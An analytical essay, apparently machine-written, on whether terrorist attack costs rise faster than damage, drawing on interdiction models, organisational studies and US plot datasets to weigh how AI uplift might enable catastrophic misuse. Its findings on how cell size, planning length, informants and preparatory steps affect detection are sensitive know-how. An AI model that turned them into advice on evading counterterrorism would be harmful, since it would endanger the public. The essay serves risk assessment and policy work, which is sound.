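# Does the cost of an attack rise faster than its damage? Large attacks, many small ones, and catastrophic misuse of AI

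## What does it mean for a large attack to cost more than in proportion?

Most terrorist attacks are small. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) counted 168,003 attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2019, using the Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue that the University of Maryland maintains. About half (50.7%) killed nobody, and another 40.1% killed between one and ten people. Only 149, or roughly one in 1,100, killed more than a hundred. The pattern has been similar in recent years. ReliefWeb's annual *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counted 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, an average of fewer than two deaths per attack. One attack that year killed more than a hundred people, compared with five in 2024. Attacks that kill thousands are rarer still. The largest remains that of 11 September 2001 in the United States, which killed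 nearly 3,000 people.

One economic explanation for this pattern is that the cost of an attack rises faster than its damage, because a bigger plot needs more people, skill and time, and gives the police more chances to notice it. If so, someone could do more harm with the same effort through many small attacks than through one large one. If the explanation is wrong, large attacks are rare for some other reason, which may be more or less likely to persist as technology changes. Testing the explanation requires more exact definitions of "cost" and "faster".

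### Cost as a function of damage

Let D stand for the damage an attack does, counted in deaths, and C(D) for what the attacker must spend to do it. Spending here means more than money. It includes the people who take part, the skill they need, the months of preparation, and the risk of capture that each of them runs. A simple formula connects the two:

C = D^β

The exponent β (beta) determines how steeply an attack's cost rises with its damage. The units of cost are arbitrary, so we can set the cost of an attack that kills one person to one unit.

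| Deaths in one attack | Cost if β = 1.5 | Cost if β = 1 | Cost if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 250 |

With β = 1.5, one attack that kills a hundred people costs 1,000 units, while a hundred attacks that kill one person each cost 100 units in total. The single attack costs ten times as much for the same number of deaths. With β = 0.8, it costs about 40 units and is cheaper than the hundred small ones. Cost is superlinear when β is above 1, meaning that ten times the damage costs more than ten times as much, and sublinear when β is below 1, meaning that each additional death costs the attacker less than the one before. When β is exactly 1, the two options cost the same. Real costs will not follow such a neat curve, and β could well be below 1 for small attacks and above 1 for large ones.

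Economists call it a diseconomy of scale when cost rises faster than output, and *The diseconomies of terrorism* (Phillips, 2011) argues that terrorism has this property. Business firms often grow large because size makes them more efficient, but the terrorist groups in the Global Terrorism Database are small and show no trend towards getting bigger. Phillips inferred that expanding the "output" of terrorism must get harder with scale. This inference is indirect, since groups might stay small because few people want to join them, and a small group can still carry out a large attack.

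In money alone, the larger of two well-known attacks cost less per victim. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, the London transport bombings of July 2005 killed 52 people and cost about $15,000, or nearly $290 per victim. The 2001 attacks cost the attackers $400,000 to $500,000, according to an estimate reported in Blakely's *The cost of 9/11*, or $130 to $170 per victim. A curve drawn through just these two attacks has a β of a little over 0.8, meaning that cost rises less than in proportion to deaths. Two famous successes are a poor sample, and the sums leave out most of what the attackers spent. The United Nations' figure of $10,000 for the Madrid train bombings of 2004, for example, seems to omit training and living costs for more than twenty people, according to another Washington Institute analysis. If large attacks do require more resources per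 victim, the extra must be in people, skill, time and risk, which these sums don't measure.

### Fixed cost and the cost of each further victim

Some costs fall due before any damage is possible, whatever the scale: finding and training a team, for instance. This is the fixed cost. Others grow with each further victim. If the fixed cost is F and each victim adds a constant amount c, then

C(D) = F + cD

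and the cost per victim is F/D + c, which falls as the attack grows. Suppose F is 50 and c is 1. An attack that kills one person costs 51 units, and an attack that kills a hundred costs 150. A hundred separate attacks cost 5,100 if the attacker has to pay the fixed cost each time, but only 150 if one trained team can carry out all of them. Whether an attacker can reuse the preparation therefore matters as much as how large it is.

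*Analysis of a Strategic Terror Organization* (Feinstein and Kaplan, 2010) models this trade-off with an organisation that can mount two kinds of attack. Short-term attacks have a low fixed cost and a relatively high cost for each extra unit of damage. Longer-term attacks take two periods to prepare and have a high fixed cost but a relatively low cost per extra unit. For illustration, suppose a short-term attack that kills D people costs 10 + 5D units and a longer-term one costs 210 + D. At ten deaths the short-term attack costs 60 units and the longer-term one 220. At fifty they cost the same, and at a hundred the short-term attack costs 510 and the longer-term one 310. In a model of this kind, large attacks are rare because few organisations can afford the fixed cost, though for those that can, each additional death adds relatively little to the total.

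An attack can have both a fixed cost and a further cost that rises faster than its damage. Suppose the fixed cost is 500 and the further cost is D^1.5, where D is the number of deaths. An attack that kills ten people then costs 53 units per victim, one that kills a hundred costs 15, and one that kills a thousand costs 32. The cost per victim is lowest at about a hundred deaths. If the fixed cost drops to 50, it is lowest at about 22 deaths. Anything that lowers the fixed cost can therefore make small attacks more attractive relative to large ones.

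In computer crime today, finding a weakness in a program costs an attacker about as much whether ten people use it or ten million, so attackers have had to spread that cost over many victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that large language models are likely to make finding weaknesses much cheaper, which could make it worthwhile to attack programs with few users.

The sublinear case is also clearest in computer crime. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked, N, adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N). Mass phishing emails and self-spreading worms are scalable. Herley treats the cost of all other attacks as proportional to N, because each target takes its own effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* had earlier used this distinction to explain that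 so many careless internet users escape harm because an attacker who must work on each victim individually will bother only with unusually valuable ones.

In the formula, Herley's scalable attacks have a β far below 1 and the rest have a β of 1. Herley has no separate category for superlinear cost, but two of his observations point towards it. Physical attacks that require getting close to the target cost far more for a million people than for one. Attacks that reach millions are also easy to notice, so they alert defenders. Herley argues that most types of attack cannot scale, though the few that do account for most of what ordinary users see. His N counts people attacked, whereas the D used for terrorism measures damage. A phishing email can reach a million inboxes and earn very little, because turning access into money is slow work.

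### Attempts and completed attacks

Many planned attacks never go ahead, which the discussion so far has ignored. In Feinstein and Kaplan's model, an attack can fail because the attackers execute it badly or because police or intelligence services stop it first (interdiction). Since the attacker still pays for failed attempts, the useful measure is the cost per completed attack, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. A plot that costs 20 units and succeeds one time in twenty costs 400 units per completed attack, while a plot that costs 100 units and succeeds four times in five costs 125.

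*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an estimate of this kind for criminals who extort small and medium-sized companies. Half of their attempts fail after about one day of effort, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and perhaps succeed. The average attempt takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days. Even if every ten-day attempt succeeds, the gang needs on average four attempts, or 17 days, for each success. These numbers are assumptions about a plausible gang, so the method is more useful than the result. Herley's rule for criminal profits follows the same logic, averaging the gain over all attacks, including failed ones, and counting every cost.

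Failed attempts can make cost superlinear even when nothing else does. Suppose the cost of an attempt rises in exact proportion to damage (β = 1), and the probability of completing it falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in damage. An attempt to kill a hundred people then costs 100 units and works one time in ten, so the cost per completed attack is 1,000 units, the same figure the formula gave for β = 1.5. Cost is therefore linear if we count only what plotters spend on each attempt, but steeply superlinear if we also count the foiled plots. The second measure matters more for prevention because it includes the effect of police work.

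### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that large attacks are "harder" may mean that large attacks cost more per victim, that they fail more often, or that few attackers want to kill on that scale. Any of these would produce a record of many small attacks and very few huge ones, so we can't tell from the record alone which is true.

Cost per victim measures the resources that go into an attempt. The failure rate measures how often attempts fail, which depends partly on how hard governments look for plots. A high failure rate raises the cost per completed attack, as the example above showed, so the two combine into one figure. That figure does not reflect whether attackers want to carry out a large attack. A group might be able to kill thousands cheaply but choose not to because it would lose its supporters. Cheaper large attacks would change little for that group, whereas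 a group held back only by cost would take advantage of them at once.

Risk analysts often estimate harm by multiplying separate factors. The harm equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the volume of attacks, the probability that each succeeds and the harm from each success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies a similar split to terrorism. In the near term, it rates a rise in the number of attempts as a realistic possibility, because AI lowers the knowledge barrier while motivation and organisation still hold people back. It gives a higher success rate the same rating, but considers an increase in severity unlikely because attackers still face the physical work and the danger of detection. This pattern of more attempts, a somewhat higher success rate and no larger attacks is roughly what we would expect if cost were superlinear, though the assessment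 rests on judgement and a small number of cases from 2025.

### Mass-casualty attacks, catastrophic misuse and uplift

From here on, a mass-casualty attack means a single attack that kills about a hundred people or more. This threshold is conventional, and the number of attacks above it depends on what counts as one attack. START, the research centre behind the Global Terrorism Database, found 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 on which attacks killed more than a hundred people, according to infoDOCKET's *Mass-Fatality, Coordinated Attacks Worldwide, and Terrorism in France* (2015). Tin and colleagues found only 149 over a longer period, probably because they counted each database entry separately and excluded ambiguous events, while START treated coordinated attacks as one occasion. By either count, about one attack in a thousand is this deadly.

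Catastrophic misuse here means people deliberately using AI to cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or more. Other definitions set very different thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, harm was catastrophic only above a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, whereas the legal threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is more than 50 people or $1 billion.

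Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio, U, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A U of 5 means that people perform the task five times as well with AI. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has created a new kind of threat. The baseline should include ordinary tools, which may be internet access in the uplift studies that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. The concept is less settled than the ratio makes it seem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls it "not well defined", and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI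 Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

If the cost of scale protects people from very large attacks, we need to know whether AI removes that cost. Measuring uplift on a single task is not enough to find out. Suppose AI cuts the cost of every attack to a fifth. With β = 1.5, an attacker on a fixed budget can then do about three times as much damage in one attack, and a hundred small attacks are still ten times cheaper than one large attack that does the same total damage. With β = 0.8, the same cut allows more than seven times the damage. The effect of a fall in β, by contrast, grows with the budget. If β drops from 1.5 to 1.2, an attacker who could have killed a hundred people can kill about 320, and one who could have killed a thousand can kill about 5,600.

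Whether cost rises faster than damage affects what AI companies should guard against. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) criticizes them for concentrating on weapons of mass destruction while terrorists already kill thousands of people a year by conventional means. That criticism is reasonable as long as cost stays superlinear, because making attacks cheaper would then mostly lead to more small ones. It is much weaker if AI makes cost rise less steeply with damage. The gap between past attacks and catastrophic ones varies by type of harm. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to cause four orders of magnitude more disruption than any on record to do $100 billion in damage. It finds that no single technical step holds attackers back, and that the main constraint is their capacity to run the operation,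 which is a cost of scale.

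## Why would a bigger plot be harder to carry out?

Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, argues that the more people take part in a plot, the more likely it is that one of them gives it away. In *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling*, Woo (2013) put the idea to a committee of the US House of Representatives as "too many terrorists spoil the plot". He developed it at Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which sells insurers computer models of earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters. RMS launched a terrorism model in 2002, when insurers had little basis for pricing another attack like that of September 2001.

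### One leak is enough

In the model, each member of a cell, the small group that plans and carries out an attack, has relatives, friends and acquaintances outside it. Woo put the number who matter at three to ten per member, according to Canadian Underwriter's *The larger the terrorist cells, the easier to foil the plot* (2010). Any of these contacts may notice something and report it, or may already be under surveillance, and the plot survives only if none of them exposes it.

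Suppose that each contact exposes the plot with probability q, independently of the others, and that each of n members has k contacts. The plot then has kn chances to leak, and it survives all of them with probability (1 − q)^(kn). It is simpler to work with p, the probability that the plot leaks through one particular member, which equals 1 − (1 − q)^k. Then

survival = (1 − p)^n

and the probability of interdiction is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

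Woo's testimony includes a table of interdiction probabilities for cells of one to ten people. The value of p, which is not stated, can be inferred from the probability for a lone plotter, 0.26.

| Members | Interdiction probability, Woo's table | Interdiction probability, formula with p = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
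| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The formula matches all ten entries to within one percentage point, and setting p to 0.2618 reproduces all of them. If each member has three outside contacts, a p of 0.26 means that each contact exposes the plot about 10% of the time, compared with 3% if each member has ten.

The table therefore contains one estimate, that the authorities stop about a quarter of lone plotters, and the other figures are calculated from it by multiplication. RMS could hardly have measured ten separate rates, because *Success of Terrorist Plots in U.S. is Dependent on Size of Terrorist* (2010) counted only 33 known threats against the United States since September 2001, or about three for each cell size. The paper presented the probabilities as results of RMS's own model, and they are not a count of real plots. RMS also has a commercial interest in them. *Terrorism Modeling* (2018) announces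 an update for the model's licensees, and Woo told Congress that the record of foiled plots should encourage a cautious expansion of the terrorism insurance market. Neither the small number of known threats nor the commercial interest makes the estimate wrong.

As outside support, Woo cites Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, who advised from hiding that a large operation against the United States should involve no more than ten people. This shows that bin Laden worried about the number of people involved, but it hardly shows that ten people have a 5% chance, since a leader who believed that would probably have set the limit much lower.

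### What a larger cell costs in people

Writing for RMS in 2020, Woo argued that terrorists try to maximise "leverage", the ratio of the loss they inflict to the cost of the operation. That cost can be measured in operatives. By Woo's interdiction figures, a plot involving n people goes ahead with probability 0.74^n. If an organisation loses the whole cell whether the police discover it or the attack goes ahead, it loses an average of n/0.74^n operatives per completed plot.

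| Members | Attempts per completed plot | Operatives per completed plot | Damage needed to match a lone attacker, per operative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7 | 5.5 times |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23 | 17 times |
| 10 | 20 | 203 | 150 times |

A ten-person plot is a better use of recruits than a one-person plot only if it does about 150 times the damage. If it did ten times the damage, β in the formula C = D^β would be about 2.2, far above the superlinear example of 1.5 in the earlier table. If it did a hundred times the damage, β would be just under 1.1.

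The average number of recruits needed per completed plot also rises faster as the cell grows. However large the cell already is, one more member multiplies that number by at least 1/0.74, or 1.35, so damage would have to grow by more than a third with every recruit to keep pace. In Woo's model, a plot with nineteen members, the number of hijackers in September 2001, has about a one in 300 chance of survival. It would have to do some 4,300 times the damage of a lone attacker to match the lone attacker's damage per recruit. By this arithmetic, even the 2001 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would be a worse use of recruits today than lone attackers who kill one person each. The hijackers did not face today's odds, however, because governments built much of the present surveillance in response to their attacks.

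### How fragile is the arithmetic?

Multiplying the risks is valid only if they are independent, but members of a cell often know the same people, which leaves fewer separate sources of leaks. Woo points out that the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had "just one family", yet his table gives every two-person cell a 0.46 probability of interdiction. If two members share all their contacts, that probability should be 0.26.

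Cells also differ in discipline. Suppose that half of all ten-person cells are careful, with a p of 0.10, and half are careless, with a p of 0.42. The average is still 0.26, but 18% of the cells complete their plots instead of 5%, and nearly all of those are careful ones. The number of people needed per completed plot falls from 203 to 57. Woo's formula applies one average risk to everybody, so it probably overstates this number for large cells.

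The assumption that the organisation loses the whole cell when a plot is discovered matters less. It held for Dhiren Barot, who planned attacks on American buildings from Britain and went to prison along with seven accomplices. Woo describes the case as potentially the costliest for US insurers since 2001. If the police caught only half of the people in foiled plots, the organisation would lose about 107 operatives for each completed ten-person plot and 1.2 for each completed lone attack. The ten-person plot would still have to do about 90 times the damage of the lone attack to do as much damage per operative lost.

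The risk p also depends on how long a plot takes and how busy the security services are. A plot that takes twice as long gives outsiders twice as much time to notice something. If p is 0.26 over six months, it rises to 0.45 over a year, and a ten-person plot's chance of survival drops from 5% to 0.2%. Larger plots tend to take longer, so Woo's curve may be too shallow on this point. *Terror Queues* treats intelligence agents who are already dealing with one plot as unavailable to find the next, so in its model p falls when there are many plots.

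Finally, a plot that escapes the police can still fail. Woo lists six major plots in the United States and Britain that the authorities did not stop between September 2001 and the Boston bombing, and only one, the London bombings of 7 July 2005, killed anybody. The table leaves out these failures, which probably affect small cells most because they have fewer skills to draw on. If half of lone attackers bungled the attack and ten-person cells never did, a ten-person cell would have to do 75 times the damage of a lone attacker instead of 150 times.

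### A cost that policing creates

If p were zero, the number of people used per completed plot would equal the size of the cell, so a ten-person cell would use ten people and a lone attacker one. In Woo's model, a large cell uses more people than that only because of interdiction, which depends on the work of police and intelligence services and on people's willingness to talk to them.

Woo accepts this and limits the model to countries with effective security services, which he takes to be those of North America, Western Europe and Australia. *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards* contrasts them with Pakistan, where Woo says most plots go ahead because of the security service's long support for Kashmiri militants. If p were 0.05 in a country with weak policing, about 60% of ten-person cells would get through, and ten people would have to do only 16 times the damage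 of one.

This may help explain why cells linked to al-Qaeda have been larger than Woo's arithmetic implies they should be. Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found that cells of sympathisers averaged just over ten participants per attack, while cells tied to the organisation's core or its affiliates averaged thirteen or fourteen. With a p of 0.26, a thirteen-person plot would survive only 2% of the time. The smaller cells of sympathisers did succeed more often, though, which agrees with the direction of Woo's effect.

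RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011) goes further and credits counterterrorism with keeping attacks small throughout the world. It argues that a shortage of supplies cannot be the reason, because terrorists used relatively small bombs in the decade after 2001 even in Iraq and Afghanistan, where munitions were easy to get. But Woo's model should hardly apply in those countries. If attacks stayed small there too, either military pressure took the place of policing or the attackers had little use for bigger ones.

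### Secrecy against coordination

Woo's formula assumes that the members of a cell are interchangeable and that the only relevant thing they do is leak. Real members also have to communicate to work together, and the police look for those communications. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, models this as a game between a leader and an operative. Only the leader knows which attack would best serve the group's political aims. The leader can send a message to explain, which brings the attack closer to what the leader wants but also makes the government more likely to identify the plot, and so makes the attack less likely to succeed. Without a message, the operative may choose badly.

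Disagreement between leaders and operatives makes the problem worse. Shapiro gives several reasons to expect this, including that people who are good at violence often want more of it than their leaders do, and that people in hiding see little of the political effects of violence. An operative with different aims has a reason to ignore instructions, so a leader who wants obedience must check what operatives do and punish those who disobey. Checking takes more messages, reports and records.

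Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, looked for such problems in ninety memoirs by members of terrorist groups from the 1880s onwards. They found serious conflicts of interest between leaders and members in 57 of the memoirs, and at least three levels of authority in 65. Twenty-five mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure, such as written records that the police could use. This last figure may well be too low, because memoirists probably leave out dull paperwork. The sample is also uneven, with many Irish authors and few Islamists.

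Some of the paperwork was petty. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander rebuked an explosives expert who had taken 75,000 rupees for his family's air tickets, booked cheaper ones and kept the difference. Such records can harm a group if the police find them. In 1986 French police seized documents of the Basque separatist group ETA from a chair factory, and the French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of damaging raids. A year later the French police caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart of the organisation.

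A lone attacker needs no accounts, and two people who trust each other need few. The burden of managing a group grows quickly with its size, because two people have one working relationship to maintain and ten people have up to 45. If the risk of a leak depended on the number of relationships instead of the number of members, the chance of interdiction would rise even faster than in Woo's table. Covert groups avoid this by keeping their members apart, which slows them down and leads to more mistakes. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo expected al-Qaeda to face that choice under pressure after 2001. A network of dispersed cells would be harder to find, but supply and coordination problems would make very large attacks harder to carry out.

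*Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* makes a similar argument about terrorist and criminal networks in general. It argues that many scholars admired these networks' flexibility and compared them with modern business firms, but overlooked how hard it is to build trust, work at a distance and stay secure at the same time. *The terrorist's dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) also finds the conflict between control and secrecy in groups in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America since the 1880s.

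### Informants and missing skills

Any recruit may be a government informant. Suppose one apparent sympathiser in twenty is. A founder who recruits nine strangers then has only a 63% chance of avoiding informants, while someone who recruits nobody runs no such risk. Informants also make recruitment harder for groups they never enter, because a plotter cannot tell whether a stranger is an informant.

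Lone plotters also risk being caught once they look for help. Woo lists five bomb plots against major American commercial buildings between 2004 and 2010. Two of them, each centred on one man, were FBI sting operations. In Britain, a man who went to buy weapons in 2005 was dealing with an agent of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Woo's figure for a cell of one therefore fits people who need no help from others. Those who need supplies or expertise have to make new contacts, who are riskier than relatives and old friends.

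Reliable people are also in limited supply. Shapiro and Siegel note that few people are willing to become terrorists, even among those who believe deeply in the cause, and that leaders often keep using operatives they know are less committed. If a group recruits its most trusted people first, each new member is a greater risk than the last, so p rises with the size of the cell. This would make large plots harder to carry out than Woo's table implies.

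Very large attacks may also require several rare skills at once. Suppose an attack needs three skills, each held by one potential recruit in twenty. If the skills are unrelated, only one person in 8,000 has all three. A group of ten people contains all three skills about 6% of the time, and a group of fifty does so about 79% of the time. A group that needs rare skills is therefore under pressure to grow before it can attempt anything, and growth exposes it to leaks. Woo likewise observed in 2002 that a more complex weapon leaves more people with knowledge that can leak out.

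Faisal Shahzad's attempted car bombing in New York in 2010 shows the opposite trade-off. He acted alone and the authorities did not find him beforehand, but he lacked the technical skill to carry out the attack and had no accomplice to supply it. If an AI system could stand in for a missing specialist, a group would need fewer people, so fewer could reveal the plot.

### Defenders respond to size

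Plotters who avoid detection still have to get past the defences around the target, and governments protect some places much better than others. John Major, then at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, observed that terrorists change course in response to defences, whereas a storm does not turn away from a seawall (Insurance Journal, *New Report Addresses Challenge of Modeling Terrorism Risk*, 2002). In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002), he therefore proposed borrowing methods from wartime operations research, including game theory and search theory, the mathematics of finding something hidden.

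Search theory suits the problem because a larger force can do more damage but is also easier to find. If damage is proportional to the number of people in the cell, n, Woo's figures give an expected damage per attempt of n × 0.74^n. This rises from 0.74 for a lone attacker to 1.2 for three people, then falls to 0.5 for ten. Beyond a fairly small cell size, adding people reduces the expected damage, even without counting the money and effort needed to recruit them.

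*Colonel Blotto in the War on Terror* (Powers and Shen, 2009) extended Major's work with a game in which attackers and defenders each divide a fixed force among several targets. In equilibrium, both sides spread their forces in proportion to the square root of each target's physical volume, so a target with a hundred times the volume attracts ten times the attacking force and ten times the defence. Attackers who want to do more damage in one place therefore meet stronger opposition there, which makes a larger attack harder even if no member of the cell reveals the plot.

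Powers and Shen found that their results for single attacks agree with target substitution, Woo's term for terrorists' tendency to switch to easier targets when security improves. Stronger defences at the most valuable places may thus raise the cost of very large attacks but barely change the cost of small ones.

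## Do bigger plots in fact fail more often?

About three quarters of lone plotters get past the police, according to Woo's table, but no more than 30% of cells with four or more members do. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) analyzed several hundred real American plots and found the opposite. Half of the plots by one person succeeded, compared with nearly three quarters of those by four or more. Plots also failed more often when they took many steps or more than a few weeks. A larger plot usually needs more steps, time and people, so it matters which of these raises the risk of failure.

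### 504 plots in the United States

The study covers 504 plots from 1980 to 2015 in the American Terrorism Study, a database that a team at the University of Arkansas compiled mainly from federal court records. The team coded a plot as successful if the plotters carried it out wholly or partly, and as unsuccessful if they called it off, their device failed completely or somebody stopped them. Participants included everyone known to have helped with the planning, even those who were never charged. Preparatory acts were confirmed steps towards that particular attack, such as meetings, purchases and thefts. A plot's length was the time from the first such act to the actual or planned date of the attack.

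Many records were incomplete. The team could count participants for 475 plots, preparatory acts for 342 and length for only 262.

| | Plots | Wholly or partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 205 | 50.2% |
| Two or three | 132 | 60.6% |
| Four or more | 138 | 73.2% |
| Up to two known preparatory acts | 147 | 68.0% |
| Three to five | 64 | 60.9% |
| Six to ten | 50 | 54.0% |
| More than ten | 81 | 23.5% |
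| Up to 21 days of planning | 60 | 83.3% |
| 22 to 90 days | 47 | 66.0% |
| 91 to 120 days | 16 | 37.5% |
| More than 120 days | 139 | 59.7% |

The success rate falls with each increase in the number of known acts, and most steeply beyond ten. Planning time has a less regular effect. The low point at three to four months rests on only 16 plots, and two more successes would have raised it to 50%. Of all the plots that lasted more than 90 days, 57% succeeded. The clearest contrast is between plots of up to three weeks and longer ones.

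*Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2016), a fuller report by the same team with data up to October 2016, supports this reading. It divided planning times differently. Plots planned for up to 20 days succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 47% to 49% in each of the three longer categories.

### Why would more people help?

In Woo's model, success always falls as the cell grows, so no value of p, the risk that a plot leaks through one particular member, can reproduce the result for participants. START also counts cancelled plots and failed devices, which Woo's table leaves out and which may affect lone plotters most. But START had expected larger groups to fail more, and called its own finding "controversial".

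START's explanation was that helpers share the preparatory work, so each attracts less attention than a lone plotter who must do all of it. For a fixed number of acts, sharing makes detection less likely only if several odd acts by one person look more suspicious than the same acts by different people. If outsiders are equally likely to notice each act whoever performs it, ten acts give them ten chances, however many people are involved.

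START described this explanation as largely conjecture, and the fuller report casts doubt on its premise, because the number of acts was not fixed. Smith and colleagues found six or more known acts in 27% of plots by one person, 44% of those by two or three and 52% of those by four or more. If the number of known acts alone decided the outcome, the success rates would have been about 55%, 49% and 46%. The actual rates were 51%, 54% and 65%. Something other than the sharing of tasks must have helped the larger groups, or at least been associated with their size.

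### The mix of movements

Ideology is the most likely candidate. Environmental extremists account for almost a quarter of the plots in the fuller report. Nearly nine in ten of their plots involved more than one person, but most were simple attacks on property, and 78% succeeded. Far-left groups, largely an older threat, also worked together and succeeded 76% of the time. Plotters inspired by al-Qaeda acted alone in 63% of cases and succeeded in only 25%. Comparing large plots with small ones in these data is therefore largely a comparison of environmental extremists with jihadists.

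Smith and colleagues' figures allow a rough test. The last column of the next table shows the success rate each category would have if plot size made no difference and every plot had the average success rate of its movement. These rates are approximate because they leave out plots outside the five main movements and because the categories are based on different subsets of plots.

| | Actual success rate | Rate expected from the mix of movements |
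|---|---|---|
| One participant | 51% | 47% |
| Two or three | 54% | 62% |
| Four or more | 65% | 68% |
| Up to two known acts | 69% | 63% |
| Three to five | 58% | 58% |
| Six or more | 28% | 52% |
| Up to 20 days | 76% | 65% |
| 21 to 95 days | 49% | 54% |
| 96 to 285 days | 48% | 54% |
| 286 days or more | 47% | 59% |

The mix of movements alone would raise the success rate from 47% to 68% as plots gain participants, which is steeper than the actual rise. Within a movement, then, extra people probably made little difference or slightly lowered the chance of success. A study of far-right plots by members of the same team supports this. *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents* (Klein, Gruenewald and Smith, 2016) found that loners and plots with fewer preparatory acts were more likely to succeed.

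The results for steps and time hold up better. Plots with six or more known acts succeeded about half as often as their mix of movements would predict. Plots lasting nearly ten months or longer had a success rate 12 percentage points lower than predicted, and those lasting up to 20 days had one 11 points higher.

Sophistication, which the team coded from the type of weapon, had a similar effect. The least sophisticated plots succeeded 79% of the time and the most sophisticated 51%. The most sophisticated plots also took longer and involved more known acts, so these are probably not three separate effects.

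### Plots under watch

The result for preparatory acts has a weakness separate from the mix of movements. Most of the recorded acts come from indictments, where prosecutors list them to prove a conspiracy. Suppose two plots each take eight steps. The police watch one throughout and foil it, but learn of the other only after the attack succeeds. The records might then show eight acts for the foiled plot and two for the successful one. The foiled plot would appear to have involved more preparation even though the two were equally complicated.

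This problem is realistic because the police often let plots continue. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) examined 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. The authorities or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of them, and in about 65% of the foiled plots, the main cause was surveillance or an informant. The authorities learned of 61 plots when the plotters had only expressed their intent. They stopped 13 at that stage, but let 14 continue until the plotters had a plan and another 12 until the final stage. Most of those 12 involved undercover officers who supplied weapons that did not work. Such plots accumulate many known acts and a long planning time because the police have already found them.

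Informants also distort the count of participants. Two thirds of the jihadist plots involved one plotter, but START classed only 14% of plots as the work of true lone wolves, who had no outside direction and no face-to-face contact with people they took to be sympathisers. Many of the other single plotters were in touch with someone, who sometimes worked for the FBI. The American Terrorism Study counts a man who plots with an informant as one participant, so it groups his failure with those of lone plotters.

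True or possible lone wolves had some success in 63% of their plots, which works out to about 12 of 19, compared with roughly 13 of the other 102 plots. The 63% is not far below the 74% in Woo's table for a cell of one.

Police decisions also affect estimates of how long plots last. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 plots between September 2001 and June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attack or attempted attack. Court papers gave the earliest and latest plausible starting dates for 30 of them. From these ranges he estimated a mean duration of 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days.

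Twenty-eight arrests over 35 plots of 270 days amount to an arrest risk of about 0.3% per plot per day. If the risk were the same every day, a three-week plot would escape arrest 94% of the time, a four-month plot 70% and a year-long plot 34%. In the American Terrorism Study, the share escaping arrest does not keep falling in this way after the first few weeks. People who can plot for a year may be unusually careful, or the police may often choose the day of arrest, so that a plot's length reflects how long they need to gather evidence.

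### Plots that leave no trace

These datasets all omit plots that nobody discovered and that never led to an attack. Kaplan's estimate leaves out plots that fizzle out. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans, at home and abroad, from 1987 to 2010, and expected that there were others not publicly known. He concluded that most plots fail because ordinary police work and domestic intelligence, including tips from the public, give the authorities precise information. He acknowledged that, because he studied only failures, he could not say how often the same methods missed a plot. For the same reason, his data cannot show whether larger plots fail more often.

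Missing records of abandoned plots probably make lone plotters look more successful than they are. Someone who plans an attack alone and loses interest leaves no record, while two people who discuss an attack may be overheard.

Research on mass shootings has the same problem, but it compares one person with two more directly. *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2022) examined American cases from 2000 to 2019. Before the shooting began, others discovered and stopped 27 of the 28 plots that involved two people (96%) and 67 of the 148 that involved one (45%). This gap is much wider than the one in Woo's table, where the figures are 46% and 26%. *Averting Tragedy*, which compared 194 averted mass public shootings with 97 completed ones, also found more co-offenders among the averted cases.

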